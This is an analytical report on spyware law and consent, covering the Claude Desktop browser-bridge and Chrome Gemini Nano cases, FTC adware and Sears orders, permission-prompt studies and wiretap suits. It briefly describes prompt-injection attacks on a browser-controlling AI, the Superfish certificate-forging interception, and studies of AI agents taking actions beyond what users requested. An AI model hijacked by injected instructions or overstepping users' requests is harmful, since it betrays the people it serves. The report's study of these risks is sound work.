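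The coalition deliberately chose broad terms. According to EDUCAUSE's *Anti-Spyware Coalition Risk Model Description*, critics had warned that developers would study any fixed definition, avoid the features it named and present their products as legitimate. A definition based on technology can also cover harmless programs, as panelists at the FTC's workshop had feared. Utah's lawmakers had to exclude cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, though people disagreed over whether cookies fit the definition. Rules about conduct avoid both problems because they cover what a company did to the user, whatever kind of program it used.

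LinuxSecurity's *Coalition Issue Definitions For 'Spyware'* noted that the draft did not explain what a developer had to do to obtain consent. The coalition partly filled this gap with a guide that ranked practices by risk. BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines* reported that the guide rated installing a program without permission as high risk, changing a browser's home page as medium risk, and collecting data with cookies as low risk. The guide also rated forms of consent, giving high marks to a download that the user started and low marks to a complicated license agreement.

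### The European rule on storing information

European law covers some of the same conduct without defining spyware or requiring deception. Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, which is best known for cookie banners, requires a user's consent before anyone stores information on the user's device or reads information already there. The 2002 text required only clear information and a right to refuse, and a 2009 amendment introduced the consent requirement. The article exempts storage that is "strictly necessary" to provide an online service the user explicitly requested, and storage needed only to transmit a communication.

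The European Union's highest court ruled in *Planet49* (2019) that the article protects any information on a device, whether or not it is personal data. Alexander Hanff, a privacy researcher who writes the blog That Privacy Guy, relies on this ruling. If he is right about how far the ruling reaches, even a short configuration file needs consent or an exception.

### Claude Desktop's browser bridge

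In April 2026 Hanff was working on his own software when he noticed a file from Anthropic in the settings folder of Brave, one of the browsers on his Mac. He had installed Claude Desktop, Anthropic's Mac application, but not Anthropic's browser extension. He described the file in That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*.

The file was part of native messaging, a standard feature of Chrome and other browsers built on the same Chromium code. A browser normally confines its extensions to a sandbox, which limits what they can do to the rest of the computer. Native messaging lets an extension communicate with a program outside it:

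1. An application puts a short text file, called a manifest, in a folder where the browser looks for such files. The manifest gives the location of a helper program and lists the extensions that may use it.
2. One of these extensions asks the browser to connect it to the helper.
3. The browser reads the manifest and checks that the extension is on the list.
4. The browser starts the helper, which runs outside the sandbox with the same permissions as the user, and passes messages between the two.

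In Hanff's case, only the first step had happened. The helper was part of Claude Desktop, and the manifest allowed three extensions to start it, but he had none of them. If he had installed one, Claude could have used the websites he was logged in to, read pages and filled in forms. Hanff took this list of abilities from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a separate tool for programmers, so it is indirect evidence of what the desktop application's bridge could do. However, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) confirms that Claude Desktop could control the browser through the extension, a feature Anthropic announced on December 18, 2025.

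Hanff then found identical manifests in the folders of seven browsers on a second Mac. The one for Chrome dated from December 20, two days after Anthropic's announcement, and the other six from January 19, 2026. Claude Desktop's own log recorded that it had installed all seven manifests. Hanff wrote that four of the browsers were not on the computer, but his listing shows that five were missing: Arc, Chromium, Edge, Opera and Vivaldi. The miscount makes little difference to his argument, because the manifest would already be there if he later installed one of them.

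Hanff also reported that Claude Desktop restored the manifests if the user deleted them. His evidence was 31 completed installations in the log and timestamps showing that the application had rewritten every file on April 16. A deleted manifest would therefore probably return, but he did not describe deleting one to check.

Hanff called the bridge a dormant spyware capability. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) disagreed with the word "spyware", explaining that the bridge does nothing without a matching extension and that native messaging is an ordinary technique. But it criticized Anthropic for installing the manifests silently and said that they gave attackers more to exploit. It reported that other users had confirmed Hanff's findings but did not describe a test of its own.

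The size of that risk is unclear. Hanff cited Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the AI to follow. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without defenses and 11.2% with them. Hanff used the figure without defenses to conclude that the feature was vulnerable about one time in four. Both figures also describe Claude working through the extension, so they do not measure the danger to someone who has only the manifest. An attacker would first have to get one of the three approved extensions into that person's browser and take control of it. Hanff presented this as a possible threat and did not claim that anyone had done it.

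### Anthropic's response and the complaint in Malta

On April 21 Hanff sent Anthropic a legal notice demanding that it release an update within 72 hours to remove the manifests. He published the notice in That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post*, where he said that Anthropic had not answered his earlier messages. Malwarebytes also asked Anthropic for comment and had not added one to its article. According to Hanff's later complaint, Claude Desktop was still writing the files on April 27.

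It is uncertain whether Anthropic later changed this behavior. The Chinese security company Antiy stated in June, in Antiy CERT's *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels* (2026), that Anthropic had added an authorization prompt, but it gave no date, version number or source. Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* (2026), which covers only the Claude Code part of the application, lists no such change between April 28 and May 12, and neither do the broader release notes that Anthropic (2026) published for June 5 to 23. Anthropic could have made the change at another time or without listing it.

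Another update made the bridge less necessary. In August, Anthropic gave Claude Cowork its own browser, which is on by default (Constantin, 2026, *Claude now has its own browser*). According to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, it needs no extension and shares nothing from the user's browser unless the user chooses to. Anthropic still recommends the extension for work on pages the user already has open, so the new browser does not show that the company removed the manifests.

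Hanff complained to Malta's data protection regulator on April 27. Eight days later the regulator transferred the complaint to Ireland, because Anthropic's Irish subsidiary is responsible for personal data from European users. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a procedure for such transfers, but the ePrivacy Directive does not. The Maltese regulator said its powers under Malta's version of the directive covered only companies established in Malta, and told Hanff to take the ePrivacy part of his complaint to Ireland himself. He expects Ireland to refuse it because his computer is in Malta. There is no public sign of a ruling as of December 2026.

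### Chrome's 4 GB AI model

In May, Hanff reported a similar discovery in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. Chrome had downloaded the weights of Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the user's computer. Chrome uses it for features such as writing help and scam detection.

On April 23, Hanff created a new Chrome profile, a separate set of browser data, for an automated test of websites. No person typed or clicked anything in it. The Mac's record of file changes showed that Chrome created a folder for the model the next afternoon and moved the downloaded file into place about 14 minutes later. Chrome's own data showed that it had assessed the computer's graphics hardware and memory. Hanff says it does this to decide which computers are suitable for the model.

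Hanff also objected to the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar. Users might assume the button runs the model on their computer, but he reported that it sends their questions to Google's servers. People who used only this button got no benefit from the 4 GB file.

The evidence that this file returns after deletion is stronger than the evidence for Claude Desktop. In Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*, the reporter deleted the folder on a Mac, and the file came back several minutes later. However, the reporter did not find the file on a colleague's laptop, and it appeared on another Mac only after a Chrome update.

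Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model supports scam detection without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes the model if the computer runs low on resources. In February 2026, before Hanff's post, Google had begun introducing a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model and prevents further downloads. Engadget noted that Hanff appeared to have missed this switch when he wrote that users could make a deletion permanent only through experimental settings, business administration tools or removing Chrome. Google also states in its documentation that Chrome may download AI models in the background, according to PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*.

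### Comparing the two cases with the rules

Utah's original definition of a context-based program would probably have missed both components, because neither an inactive bridge nor a file of model weights monitors anyone. Rules about conduct fit better, although the evidence is much stronger for some elements than for others.

| Element | Claude Desktop bridge | Gemini Nano in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
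| Hidden | Hard to notice, but not disguised | Hard to notice, but Google's documentation mentions such downloads |
| Unasked | Yes | Yes |
| Persistent | Probably | Yes, unless the user turns it off in settings |
| Harmful | Possible security risk, no known attack | Uses storage and bandwidth |
| Intentionally deceptive | Little evidence | Little evidence |

Neither company used anything like Sony BMG's rootkit. The files were in folders that macOS hides by default, where ordinary users would not know to look. But native messaging works only if the manifest is in the browser's folder, and Anthropic's name was in the filename. Hanff found no screen in Claude Desktop, the browser or macOS that listed the manifests. Chrome's folder had the obscure name "OptGuideOnDeviceModel."

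The clearest element in both cases is that the vendor did not ask for permission. Installing files without permission meets the Anti-Spyware Coalition's definition if the files affect security or the use of the computer's resources, which they arguably do. It may also violate Article 5(3), unless the files were strictly necessary for something the user had requested. Anthropic would struggle to argue that they were necessary for people without the extension, especially for browsers those people did not have. As Hanff suggested, Claude Desktop could wait until the user installs the extension and then add the manifest to that browser only.

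Google has a better argument, because scam protection is plausibly part of the browser that people chose to install. But Chrome evidently works without the model, since Google lets users remove it and Chrome deletes it when resources are low. A broad reading of Article 5(3) could also create problems for ordinary software, because applications store new files with almost every update and asking for consent each time would be impractical. A regulator would have to decide which files belong to the product the user requested. It would be easier to argue that a file in Chrome's own folder belongs to the requested product than one that Anthropic put in another company's browser.

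California's ban on reinstallation seems relevant to both cases, but it may not apply. The act defines software as instructions in a programming language that a computer executes. A manifest is a configuration file, and model weights are numbers that another program uses in its calculations. Lawmakers in 2004 had little reason to consider whether an AI model counted as software. The act also protects a removal only if the user carried it out "properly," and Google could argue that the proper method is the switch in settings.

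The known harm to each user is small. Hanff points out that 4 GB could use up a month's mobile data in some countries, but most people with suitable computers would lose only some disk space. The number of affected computers therefore matters under the FTC's unfairness test. Google does not publish the figure for Chrome, so Hanff's middle estimate of 500 million is an assumption. The FTC would also have to weigh the benefits of scam detection. The bridge did not benefit people without the extension, but the only injury to them so far is the risk of an attack.

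Intentional deception is the weakest element. Claude Desktop listed each installation in its own log, which a company trying to conceal them would probably not do. Antiy thought that Anthropic wanted to make the product easier to use and avoid permission prompts. Google had not told the user in Hanff's test how large the download would be or when it would happen, but it had published some information and was already introducing a way to refuse. Internal documents could change this assessment if, for example, they showed that either company had decided against asking users because too many would say no.

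## When a disclosure produces consent

Anthropic and Google installed files without asking. Many adware companies, by contrast, had a license agreement that described their software and a user who then installed it. Between 2006 and 2009, the FTC settled three cases in which it treated such agreements as inadequate. In 2008, a New York court reached the opposite result about one of the same companies.

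### Free programs with adware attached

Zango and DirectRevenue distributed their adware through networks of affiliates, which bundled it with free games, screen savers and utilities. The FTC called these free programs "lureware." The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of DirectRevenue LLC* (2007) alleged that one of DirectRevenue's own websites offered a program to "GET RID OF POPUP ADS NOW! FREE!" and bundled it with software that displayed pop-up ads.

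In many cases, users could learn about the adware only by following one or more links to a multi-page agreement. The links were in a corner of the web page or in a dialog box, and users could install the program without opening them. The FTC alleged similar methods at Zango, where some affiliates also exploited security flaws to install the adware without notice.

The FTC reasoned that a company offering a free game implies that the user will get a game. It said that adware that monitors browsing and displays ads would affect the user's decision to install the game, so failing to disclose the adware adequately was deceptive. The FTC had made a similar allegation against Advertising.com, which bundled adware with a free security program called SpyBlast. The FTC did not object to adware itself. "If consumers choose to receive pop-up ads, so be it," said Lydia Parnes, the head of its consumer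 protection bureau, when the FTC announced the Zango settlement.

Both orders barred the companies from installing any software without "express consent." The order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Zango, Inc* (2007) defined this as two steps:

1. Before showing the license agreement, and separately from it, the company clearly and prominently discloses the software's material terms.
2. The user clicks a button whose label makes clear that it will start the download or installation, or does something similar.

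A "clear and prominent" disclosure had to be unavoidable and in understandable language. An ordinary consumer had to be able to read and understand it in the time it stayed on the screen. It had to appear on the main page of any ad for the software, and the company could not contradict it elsewhere in the ad. For DirectRevenue, the FTC specified that the material terms include the program's nature, its purpose, and its effects on the computer.

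A software trade association worried that these terms would become the standard for every download. In a March letter, the FTC (2007) replied that the terms were "fencing-in relief," restrictions that go beyond the violation to stop a particular company from doing something similar. But it held to its principle that buried disclosures do not correct a misleading impression, and said it would judge case by case any disclosures made only in a license agreement. The principle also applied outside software. The letter cited *FTC v. Cyberspace.com*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2006 that fine print could not undo a deceptive overall impression.

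The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, then asked for the separate disclosure in the Sony BMG order too. The FTC (2007) thought this was unnecessary because Sony BMG's on-screen disclosures already had to be unavoidable. It explained that the only unavoidable part of a license agreement is the first screen that appears automatically. A company could therefore comply by putting the information on that screen, but not further down.

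Better terms did not always improve behavior. In *Zango's Compliance Problems*, Edelman documented widespread installations in 2007 that still disclosed nothing outside the license agreement.

### Sears and line 75

Sears Holdings, which owned the Sears and Kmart store chains, was a harder case. It had told people that its software would track them, and the software did what the license agreement described. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Sears Holdings Management Corporation* (2009) sets out how people came to install it between April 2007 and January 2008:

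1. A pop-up box invited 15 of every 100 visitors to the two chains' websites to join "My SHC Community." It did not mention any software.
2. People who entered an email address received an invitation offering $10 if they joined and kept the software for at least a month. Partway through, Sears wrote that "research software will confidentially track your online browsing."
3. A landing page repeated the benefits of membership, again without mentioning the software.
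4. A registration page asked for personal details. Below them was the license agreement, in a box that showed ten lines at a time. The description of what the software did began around line 75.
5. The user ticked a box to confirm having read and accepted the agreement, and then installed the software from a page that did not describe it.

The description at line 75 was fairly thorough. Sears disclosed that the software monitored all internet activity on the computer, including secure sessions in which people checked their accounts, and that this might include financial or health information. In practice, the software sent Sears's servers the text of bank statements, prescription records and library borrowing histories, as well as the senders, recipients and subjects of some emails. It ran constantly without a visible icon, but it appeared in Add or Remove Programs.

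Benjamin Googins, an anti-spyware researcher at Computer Associates, criticized the installation process in December 2007. Edelman agreed the next month in *The Sears "Community" Installation of ComScore*. According to SC Magazine, Edelman used the Zango and DirectRevenue settlements as his benchmark.

The FTC's only count was deception. The sentence in the invitation was true, because the software did track online browsing, but someone who read it would not expect Sears to copy their bank statements or record activity unrelated to the internet. The FTC alleged that this information would have mattered to people deciding whether to install the software, and that Sears had failed to disclose it adequately. People could find it only by scrolling through about seven boxfuls of text after deciding to join, which under the FTC's theory was too late to change the expectations set by the short description.

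The FTC required Sears to make several disclosures before anyone installed tracking software from it again. They had to be clear and prominent, and on a separate screen that came before any license agreement or privacy policy. Sears had to state

- all the types of data the software would monitor, record or transmit, including whether they covered secure sessions, online accounts, or financial or health information,
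- how the data might be used, and
- whether a third party might use it.

The user then had to agree by clicking a button that was not preselected and that clearly started the installation and data collection. Sears also had to stop collecting data from the existing software within three days, destroy the data it had already collected within five, and help people uninstall the program.

The settlement alarmed some lawyers. Raul, McNicholas and colleagues argued in *End of the Notice Paradigm?* that it conflicted with established practice and could create substantial uncertainty for online commerce. An insurance trade group objected that most companies that collect data online give notice and let people opt out, rather than asking for express consent first. The FTC (2009) answered that it was not setting a new standard for the internet, and that the order was much broader than the conduct it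 had called deceptive. Other companies therefore have no general duty to provide a separate screen, but they risk a deception case if their description of their software leaves out its most intrusive functions.

### Why the FTC narrowed the Sears order

The order covered almost any software that recorded or transmitted information about activity on a computer, and it counted phones as computers. In October 2017, Sears asked the FTC to exempt the ordinary data collection of its shopping apps, and the FTC agreed in February 2018. The *Order Reopening and Modifying Order* gave the example of an app that remembers what a customer has put in the shopping cart. Under the original order, Sears had needed to disclose this prominently and get the customer's express consent.

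The FTC thought such notices were counterproductive. Customers expect a shopping app to remember their cart, so they learn nothing useful from the notice, and a request for express consent may make them think the app is doing something unusual. Competitors did not have to interrupt their customers this way. The FTC therefore exempted software that tracks only its own configuration, whether it works as represented, and how people use it.

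Consumer groups wanted the exemption for use of the program to cover only data needed for something the customer had requested. The FTC refused, because Sears would then have needed express consent to recommend products based on a customer's earlier shopping in the app. But it left the full requirements in place for unexpected tracking, including by software that monitors what people do in other apps. The FTC therefore kept its original theory and made explicit that special notice is for things users would not expect.

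### New York v. Direct Revenue

New York's attorney general had sued DirectRevenue over the same adware, arguing in part that it was deceptive to disclose certain information only in the license agreement. According to Goldman's *New York v. Direct Revenue Amicus Brief*, three outside lawyers filed a brief expressing concern about this theory because so many online businesses rely on agreements that people click to accept.

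The state's evidence came from 29 tests by its investigators. In seven of them, the investigators dealt directly with DirectRevenue and saw a dialog box with a link to the license agreement and the choices "Yes" and "No." They clicked "Yes" six times, and the adware installed. In *People v Direct Revenue, LLC* (Cahn 2008), a state trial judge held that these clicks created a binding contract that barred any claim of deception. Users did not have to read the agreement, as long as they had a clear way to refuse and an opportunity to read it, which the link provided. The state had not identified anything false in the agreement or alleged that DirectRevenue told consumers anything that contradicted it.

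The other 22 tests involved distributors. The adware installed in 21 of them, including 12 without any click of consent. Cahn dismissed these claims because the distributors were independent contractors, DirectRevenue's contract required them to get consent, and the state had not shown that the company was responsible for their misconduct. The decision therefore doesn't establish that users had consented to those installations. A federal court in Illinois had earlier refused to enforce an arbitration clause in DirectRevenue's license because the company had not displayed the license before or during installation, according to Stanford CIS (2005).

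Cahn's reasoning is partly compatible with the FTC's. The FTC requires a misleading impression created outside the agreement, and Sears had created one with its phrase about online browsing. Cahn saw no such statement by DirectRevenue. But the two disagree about what a free offer implies. The FTC thought that offering a free program without adequately mentioning the adware was misleading in itself and that an optional link did not correct this, while Cahn thought the link did.

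Neither authority is very strong, because the FTC's adware and Sears cases ended in settlements and Cahn's ruling came from a single trial court applying state law. But a federal appeals court has supported the FTC's general point about fine print, so an AI vendor would be unwise to rely on an accurate license agreement if its advertising suggests something narrower.

### A notice for an email assistant

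Suppose a company sells a desktop assistant that sorts email and drafts replies. The Sears order would not bind this company, but it can serve as a model. The narrowed version would probably still call for full notice, because a mailbox contains much more than information about how someone uses the assistant. On a separate screen before the license agreement, the company might write:

> **This assistant reads your email and sends it to our servers.** It can read every message and attachment in the mailbox you connect, including old messages. These may contain bank statements, medical results, purchases and private messages from other people. We use this information only to sort your mail and draft replies. Northfield AI, which supplies our AI model, also receives it and may keep it for 30 days to check for misuse. The assistant can move messages between folders, but it cannot send or delete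 anything unless you approve it.

Two buttons would appear below this text, "Install and let it read my email" and "Cancel," with neither preselected. The last paragraph of the text goes beyond the Sears order, which concerned data. It comes from the DirectRevenue order's requirement to disclose a program's purpose and effects.

Six months later, the company releases an update that adds memory and shopping and replaces the model. The first notice is now wrong in several places, so the company would need another:

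> **We want to change what your assistant can do.**
>
> **Memory.** The assistant will keep notes about you, based on your new and old email. We will store them until you delete them.
>
> **Shopping.** The assistant will be able to use shops where you are signed in. It will see your baskets, past orders and saved addresses, and can spend up to $50 without asking you.
>
> **New model.** Eastlake AI will receive your email instead of Northfield AI. The assistant may sort messages and write replies differently.

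The user should be able to accept memory and refuse shopping. The Sears order does not clearly require separate choices, but the company would learn little from a single "Update" button about what the user wanted. If the company earns commissions from shops, disclosing the assistant's aims also becomes an issue.

The older orders may not require the second notice at all. They apply before a user downloads or installs software, and a company can add memory or change the model on its own servers without installing anything. The better argument for fresh consent is the FTC's position, taken in 2012 and repeated when it modified the Sears order, that companies need express consent for material retroactive changes to their privacy promises. Building a memory from old email is a good example of such a change, since the company had promised to use that email only for sorting and replies.

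A company might argue instead that the user agreed to future changes at the start. DirectRevenue's license allowed it to "install added features or functionality or additional software" without further notice. Cahn quoted this clause without criticizing it, though the decision did not depend on it. Under the FTC's approach, such a clause would do little to correct the user's impression that they were getting an email assistant.

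Even a conscientious company could not put everything in these notices:

| Fact | When the company can state it |
|---|---|
| Which mailbox the assistant can read | In advance |
| Whether the data leaves the computer | In advance |
| Which companies receive the data | In advance, but updates may change it |
| Which actions need approval | In advance, but updates may change it |
| What the assistant remembers, and for how long | The general rule in advance, but not each note |
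| How a new model will behave | Only roughly, from testing |
| Which messages or websites it will open for a task | Not predictable |
| Whether it will misunderstand or exceed a request | Not predictable in a particular case |

Sears could describe its tracking software completely because the program did the same thing on every computer. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that an agent decides which tools to use as it works, and that the user may not see those decisions. The company can still promise limits, such as the $50 cap, but only if ordinary software enforces them. An instruction to the model is not a reliable limit, as the Meta researcher who lost her emails discovered.

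Vendors already change how much users supervise an agent. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from August 14 an automated check would replace most approval prompts in new sessions on several plans. Users who had never chosen a setting would get a notice and start in the new mode automatically, while some who had chosen another setting would be asked whether to switch. The FTC rejected the first arrangement, notice with an opt-out, for Sears's tracking software. But Anthropic's change affects supervision, not data collection, so the Sears terms would not clearly cover it even if they applied to Anthropic.

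### Whether people read permission prompts

A company could leave the facts it can't predict out of its notice and ask for permission when they arise, but this works only if people pay attention to the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people who see many prompts stop looking closely at what they approve.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers swapped one prompt for a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects,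 so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing the permission prompts.

Yan found a less extreme version of the problem among 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated assistant as it took 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

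People who set rules in advance chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. About 60% of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead, and users had approved 133 of those 148. People who set no rules and reviewed each action individually blocked about 20 percentage points more of the unrequested actions. Asking people for their preferences in advance therefore did not make them more careful when the assistant asked again.

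Smaller studies suggest some reasons. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, and found that trust, time and fatigue also affect how closely people monitor an agent.

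Many of these prompts would meet much of the FTC's definition of "clear and prominent." They are unavoidable and separate from the license agreement, and they stay on the screen until the user responds. They fail mainly because the definition also requires that users understand them. A technically accurate command tells little to someone who cannot work out what it will do, much as line 75 told little to people joining the Sears community.

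The studies tested repeated prompts, so they do not show that people would ignore a single notice before installation. Some evidence suggests that people engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan because it is bad rather than dangerous.

Better wording may also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen that explained the consequence of the pending action. With this screen, participants showed better comprehension, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions than with a log containing the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure of the last result. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* let people set a boundary, such as allowing email only to addresses at their own company, and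 prompted them again only when the agent tried to cross it. Participants gave limited permissions in 46% of their decisions, compared with 13% with ordinary prompts, and about 42% of the agent's actions needed no new prompt.

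## Undisclosed data flows and lawsuits by users

A permission prompt can show users that an assistant is about to open a file, but it rarely shows where the contents will go. Users need to know what data is sent, who receives it and why. If the vendor leaves any of these unclear, the data flow is undisclosed.

A company can disclose one part of a data flow and hide another. Suppose an email assistant truthfully tells users that it sends their messages to the vendor's servers to draft replies. If the vendor also trains a model on the messages without saying so, it has hidden a purpose. If contractors read some of them to check the model's work and users aren't told, it has hidden a recipient. Sears was vague mainly about what data it collected, while Sony BMG did not mention that its player connected to the internet.

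The purpose of a data flow is the hardest part to discover from outside a company, because it can't be seen in network traffic. It usually appears only in the company's contracts, policies and internal documents.

### Carrier IQ and Superfish

Carrier IQ made diagnostic software that mobile networks put on phones to investigate problems such as dropped calls. The company said the software was on more than 140 million phones. In November 2011 Trevor Eckhart, a systems administrator, posted a video in which an HTC phone's system log recorded the keys he pressed, an incoming text message and a web search sent over an encrypted connection. Few phone owners had heard of Carrier IQ, and there was no easy way to turn its software off.

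Data can be logged on a phone without being sent anywhere. The security researcher Dan Rosenberg reverse-engineered Carrier IQ's software and found that it could report dialed numbers, locations and web addresses, but he found no code for collecting the text of messages or web pages. Carrier IQ admitted that a bug had nevertheless captured some text messages in coded form. The FTC later blamed the log on HTC, which had left debugging code switched on in the software it wrote to work with Carrier IQ's. As a result, other apps that could read the log could see the data, and in many cases HTC received it too, though nobody had planned for either. In 2013 the FTC settled with HTC over this and other security failures, requiring it to fix the phones and accept outside security reviews for 20 years.

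Lenovo's case involved deliberate interception. From August 2014 until early 2015, the company sold laptops with VisualDiscovery, a program made by Superfish, preinstalled. When users moved the cursor over a product on a shopping site, the program showed ads for similar-looking products. To do this, it had to read web pages, including encrypted ones.

An encrypted website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an organization that the computer trusts. VisualDiscovery defeated this check as follows:

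1. The laptop came with a Superfish certificate on Windows's list of trusted signers.
2. When the user opened a bank's website, for example, VisualDiscovery intercepted the request, connected to the bank itself and decrypted the page.
3. It created a false certificate for the bank and signed it with Superfish's key.
4. The browser trusted Superfish, so it accepted the false certificate and displayed the usual padlock.
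5. VisualDiscovery could then read and change everything that passed between the browser and the bank.

Every laptop had the same signing key, protected by a password that a researcher cracked within hours. An attacker on the same Wi-Fi network could use the key to impersonate any website.

According to the FTC, Superfish received only limited information, such as the websites people visited and their IP addresses, but it could have collected passwords and Social Security numbers at any time. Lenovo's users saw a pop-up about the program on their first visit to a shopping site. It described the shopping suggestions but not the interception, and if users closed it, the program stayed on. The FTC alleged that this was deceptive and that preinstalling such software without adequate notice or consent was unfair. Under the 2017 settlement, Lenovo needs express consent for preinstalled software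 of this kind.

### Vizio and Avast

From February 2014, software on Vizio's televisions captured a selection of the pixels on the screen, second by second, and sent them to Vizio, which identified what people were watching by matching the pixels against a database of programs, films and commercials. This worked whether the picture came from cable, a DVD player or a streaming device. Vizio also installed the software remotely on older sets people already owned. It sold the viewing histories along with IP addresses, which let other companies add details such as the household's income, age and education.

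Vizio called the setting that controlled all this "Smart Interactivity" and said it enabled "program offers and suggestions." The description gave a harmless purpose but omitted what viewing data Vizio collected and who bought it. In 2017 the FTC alleged deception and unfairness. Maureen Ohlhausen, then its acting chairman, supported the deception counts but doubted that the agency had thought hard enough about whether sharing viewing data causes "substantial injury." Private plaintiffs face much the same difficulty in showing that the sharing harmed them.

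Avast is the clearest example of a hidden recipient. It promoted its antivirus programs and browser extensions as protection against online tracking. People expected these products to examine the websites they visited, but according to the FTC, Avast also sold detailed browsing records to more than 100 companies from 2014 to 2020 through a subsidiary, Jumpshot. Where Avast mentioned sharing data at all, it promised that the data would be anonymous and combined with other people's, but many records carried a persistent identifier for each browser, which buyers could use to trace browsing back to individuals.

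Under the 2024 settlement, Avast may not sell browsing data from its own products for advertising. It also had to delete the data it had given Jumpshot and any algorithms Jumpshot derived from that data.

| Case | Regulators | Users' class action |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier IQ | FTC order against HTC, no fine | $9 million settlement |
| Superfish | FTC order, no fine; $3.5 million to 32 states | $8.3 million settlement |
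| Vizio | $2.2 million to the FTC and New Jersey | $17 million settlement |
| Avast | $16.5 million to the FTC | Wiretap suit over a browser extension dismissed |

The payments were small relative to the number of devices. Vizio's class settlement covered about 16 million televisions and came to about a dollar per set before legal fees.

### What users have to prove

Users who sue in federal court must first show that they suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. Showing that a company broke a statute is not enough. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) traces this approach to two Supreme Court decisions, *Spokeo v. Robins* and *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. *TransUnion* limited damages to class members who had been concretely harmed, which cut the class by more than 6,000 people.

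In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied the rule to Clarity, a Microsoft tool that records what visitors do on a website. The plaintiff in *Popa v. Microsoft* had not identified anything embarrassing or otherwise private that Clarity collected. The judges compared the tool to a store clerk who watches customers. A California judge used similar reasoning in October 2026 to dismiss a suit over Meta's tracking code and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*.

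Secretly listening to a conversation is easier to recognize as an injury because people could sue over snooping long before computers existed. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a federal judge in Illinois accepted that a caller had standing to sue over an AI phone service that transcribed her call to a dental clinic. The standing rule applies only in federal courts, so plaintiffs with a weak claim of injury may do better in state court.

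Plaintiffs must also deal with consent. Courts have disagreed about how much a license agreement or privacy policy covers, as they did over adware. In September 2026, a California judge dismissed a suit that accused Meta of secretly capturing voiceprints, because the user had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up (Law360, *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). Three months earlier, another California judge let Chrome users pursue wiretap claims because Google had not yet shown that they consented (Mealey's, *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google*, 2026).

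Most of the recent suits rely on wiretap laws. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows an interception if one person in the conversation consents. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) requires everyone's consent, and it provides damages of $5,000 per violation (Batt, 2026, *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*). Plaintiffs therefore do not have to put a price on their lost privacy. A class of a million people could in theory claim $5 billion, which gives even a company with a good defense a reason to settle.

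These laws have two limits that matter for assistants. They cover communications that someone acquires in transit, so an assistant that reads old email in a mailbox may fall outside them. They also exempt the parties to a conversation, and a person who types a question to a chatbot is arguably communicating with its vendor. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit relied on this exemption to uphold the dismissal of the suit over Avast's extension. The plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that the extension's owner was an outsider to their communications with search engines, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025). The exemption did not affect the FTC's own Avast case, because Section 5 does not require an interception.

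### When a vendor counts as an eavesdropper

Many companies now use another firm's AI to answer or transcribe calls, often without the customer knowing that the AI vendor is involved. Whether the vendor is an eavesdropper depends on which of two old California cases its situation more closely resembles. Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California discussed both cases in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

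In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own phone call and later played the tape to other people. He did not break the wiretap law, because a person always knows that the other party to a conversation is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone else secretly listen to her call with her ex-husband. This counted as eavesdropping, even though one party to the call had requested it.

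Some courts apply an "extension" test, which treats an AI vendor that only captures and stores data for its client as the client's tool, like a tape recorder, and not as a third party. Other courts apply a "capability" test, which asks whether the vendor could use the data for its own benefit. A vendor that could do so can be a third party even if it never does.

The argument for the capability test comes from the wording of CIPA. One clause prohibits reading a communication in transit without everyone's consent, and another prohibits using what was learned that way. If a vendor violated the first clause only by using the data, the second would add almost nothing. In *Ribas*, the person who listened was also liable regardless of what they meant to do with the information.

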